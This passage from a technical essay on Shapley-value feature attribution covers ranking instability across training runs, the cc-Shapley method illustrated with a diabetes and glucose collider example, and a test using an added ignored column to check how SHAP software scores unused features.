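To prove this, suppose income scores higher than debt in the model from one training run, and lower in the model from another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is not faithful to the model in which debt scores higher.

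The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, because one fixed list cannot match two lists that disagree. Correlation between features makes such disagreement likely, since a model can rely on either of two similar features with little loss of accuracy, but the contradiction does not require correlation. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

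The theorem is a problem for someone who treats the ranking from one training run as a fact about the world. It does not concern the dummy axiom, and it is not evidence that Shapley values misdescribe a model. Caraker and colleagues write that SHAP correctly computes the values for each model. A bank that has to explain a decision needs a ranking for the model that made it, and that ranking does not have to be stable across training runs.

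The conditional function does not generally solve this problem. For example, suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.8, and one model returns the first feature while another returns the second. In each model, the marginal scores have an average absolute value of 0.80 for the used feature and 0 for the ignored one. For the conditional scores, the averages are 0.58 and 0.32. The gap is smaller, but the scores still rank the features in opposite orders for the two models.

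Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging the absolute scores, so that similar features can tie. If some models use only the first of two similar features and others use only the second, both receive credit in the average, even with the marginal function. The average describes what the training procedure tends to use, so it can credit a feature that the deployed model ignores.

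Their numerical predictions are less well supported than the theorem. For boosted trees, they derive that the favored feature in a correlated pair should receive $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the credit of the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 5.26, but the split-count ratios they measured were 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3. They checked 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This confirms that the results follow from the stated assumptions, but not that real training software meets those assumptions. The central theorem assumes only that two disagreeing models exist. The title page lists all three as independent researchers and names no journal or conference, so the manuscript is best treated as a preprint without confirmed peer review.

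### A standard based on the outcome in the world

A scientist may want to understand a disease rather than a model that predicts it. Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that ordinary conditional scores can mislead for this purpose too, even if the model is perfect. They replace the model's output with the outcome $Y$ itself, so a feature's contribution is the change in the expected outcome when someone learns the feature's value.

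Their example is a blood glucose test for diabetes, taken by a patient who has ignored the instruction not to eat breakfast. Glucose depends on the carbohydrates eaten, on diabetes and on random noise:

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others. Carbohydrate intake $C$ and the noise $U$ are both normally distributed. $C$ has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and $U$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on whether a patient has diabetes.

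Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 140 and a carbohydrate intake of 80 from a large breakfast. The glucose reading alone raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to 61%. Adding carbohydrate intake then lowers it to 37%, because the breakfast explains part of the high reading. If carbohydrate intake is added first, the probability stays at 15%. Its conditional score is the average of 0 and −0.24, or −0.12. A reader could take this negative score to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

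The misleading association is an example of collider bias. Diabetes and breakfast are independent, but both affect glucose. Among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. To remove this effect, Martin and Haufe observe the feature they are scoring but treat the other known features as if someone had set them from outside:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=E\left[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\right]-E\left[Y\mid do(S)\right]$$

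They average these contributions with Shapley's usual weights. If someone sets glucose to 140, the reading no longer carries information about diabetes or breakfast. Learning the carbohydrate intake then doesn't change the 15% probability of diabetes, so carbohydrates contribute nothing, whether they are added before or after glucose.

| Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
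| Conditional function | −0.12 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The patient's probability of diabetes is 0.22 above the average, so the cc-Shapley scores do not add up to the difference they are supposed to explain. In each contribution, cc-Shapley treats the scored feature differently from the other features. The contributions therefore do not come from a single game, and Shapley's efficiency axiom does not apply to their total.

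This standard would be wrong in both directions about what a model uses. A good model for diabetes has to use carbohydrate intake to interpret the glucose reading. An engineer who removed the feature because its score was zero would raise this patient's predicted risk from 37% to 61%. The formula also contains the outcome but not the model, so a feature associated with the outcome can receive credit even if the model does not use it.

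The scores do not identify causes either. In this example, glucose gets 0.34 because it is a symptom of diabetes, and changing the reading would not give anyone the disease. Martin and Haufe intervene on the surrounding features but only observe the one they are scoring. Their method measures a feature's association with the outcome after removing misleading associations created by the other features.

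Scoring each feature alone is a simpler way to avoid collider bias. In the example, carbohydrate intake has no association with diabetes and would score zero. But this method misses features that matter only in combination. If the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, neither feature is informative alone, but together they determine the outcome. cc-Shapley gives each of them 1/4 when the outcome is 1.

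This approach requires the analyst to know which variables causally affect which others. Martin and Haufe also assume that the listed variables have no hidden common causes. If the assumed causes are wrong, the scores can be wrong too. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from Shapley values computed from data alone, because the same data can fit several causal structures.

### A test with an added column

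Anyone who can run a model can check how their software treats ignored features by adding a column that the model certainly ignores and looking at that column's score.

1. Write a function that takes a table with two columns, $x_1$ and $z$, and returns $x_1$.
2. Generate several thousand rows. Draw $x_1$ and a noise value $u$ independently from a standard normal distribution, and set $z=0.8x_1+0.6u$. The correlation between $x_1$ and $z$ is then 0.8.
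3. Add a third column $w$ of independent standard normal noise. The function ignores this column as well.
4. Explain several inputs in which $z$ and $w$ are well away from zero, using the same settings as in real work.
5. Repeat the calculation with more sampled subsets, and then with more rows.

The correct scores are known in advance. The marginal function gives $z$ a score of zero, while the conditional function gives it $0.4z$, which is 0.4 when $z=1$ and 0.8 when $z=2$. Both functions give $w$ a score of zero.

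| Result | What it shows about the software |
|---|---|
| $z$ and $w$ both score zero for every input | It uses a marginal or baseline function, or draws each missing column separately |
| $z$ scores about $0.4z$ and $w$ scores about zero | It uses the conditional function |
| $w$ has a nonzero score that shrinks or changes sign with more subsets | The score contains sampling error |
| $w$ has a nonzero score that persists with more subsets but shrinks with more rows | It estimates the relationships between columns from too little data |

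If both columns score zero, the sum of all the scores helps identify the value function. For a marginal function, the sum is the prediction minus the average prediction, and for a baseline function, it is the prediction minus the output at the reference input. The reference input should have an output that differs from the average prediction, because otherwise the two sums would be equal. It should also differ from the explained input in $z$ and $w$, or those columns would score zero for that reason alone.

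The small function is easy to explain, so it is worth repeating the test with the real model. The second test adds $z$ and $w$ to the real data, with $z$ based on a standardized feature that strongly affects the predictions. A wrapper then deletes both columns before passing each row to the model. The model is not retrained, because the new version might use $z$. The score of $z$ no longer has a simple formula, but the marginal and baseline functions still give it exactly zero. The original features provide another check, because adding the new columns leaves their exact marginal scores the same but can change their conditional scores, as in the NHANES study.

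A few extreme values of $w$ are also worth trying, because a test at typical values could miss false credit. Zhao and colleagues found false credit for their noise column at rare values even with a large training set.

Programs that read decision trees directly need a different test because they cannot use the wrapper. Adding a column would not distinguish path-dependent TreeSHAP from the marginal version, because both give zero to any column that no tree splits on. The earlier tree that splits on $x_1$ first does distinguish them, because at the input (1, 1) the path-dependent version gives $x_1$ a score of 0.15 and the marginal version gives it zero.
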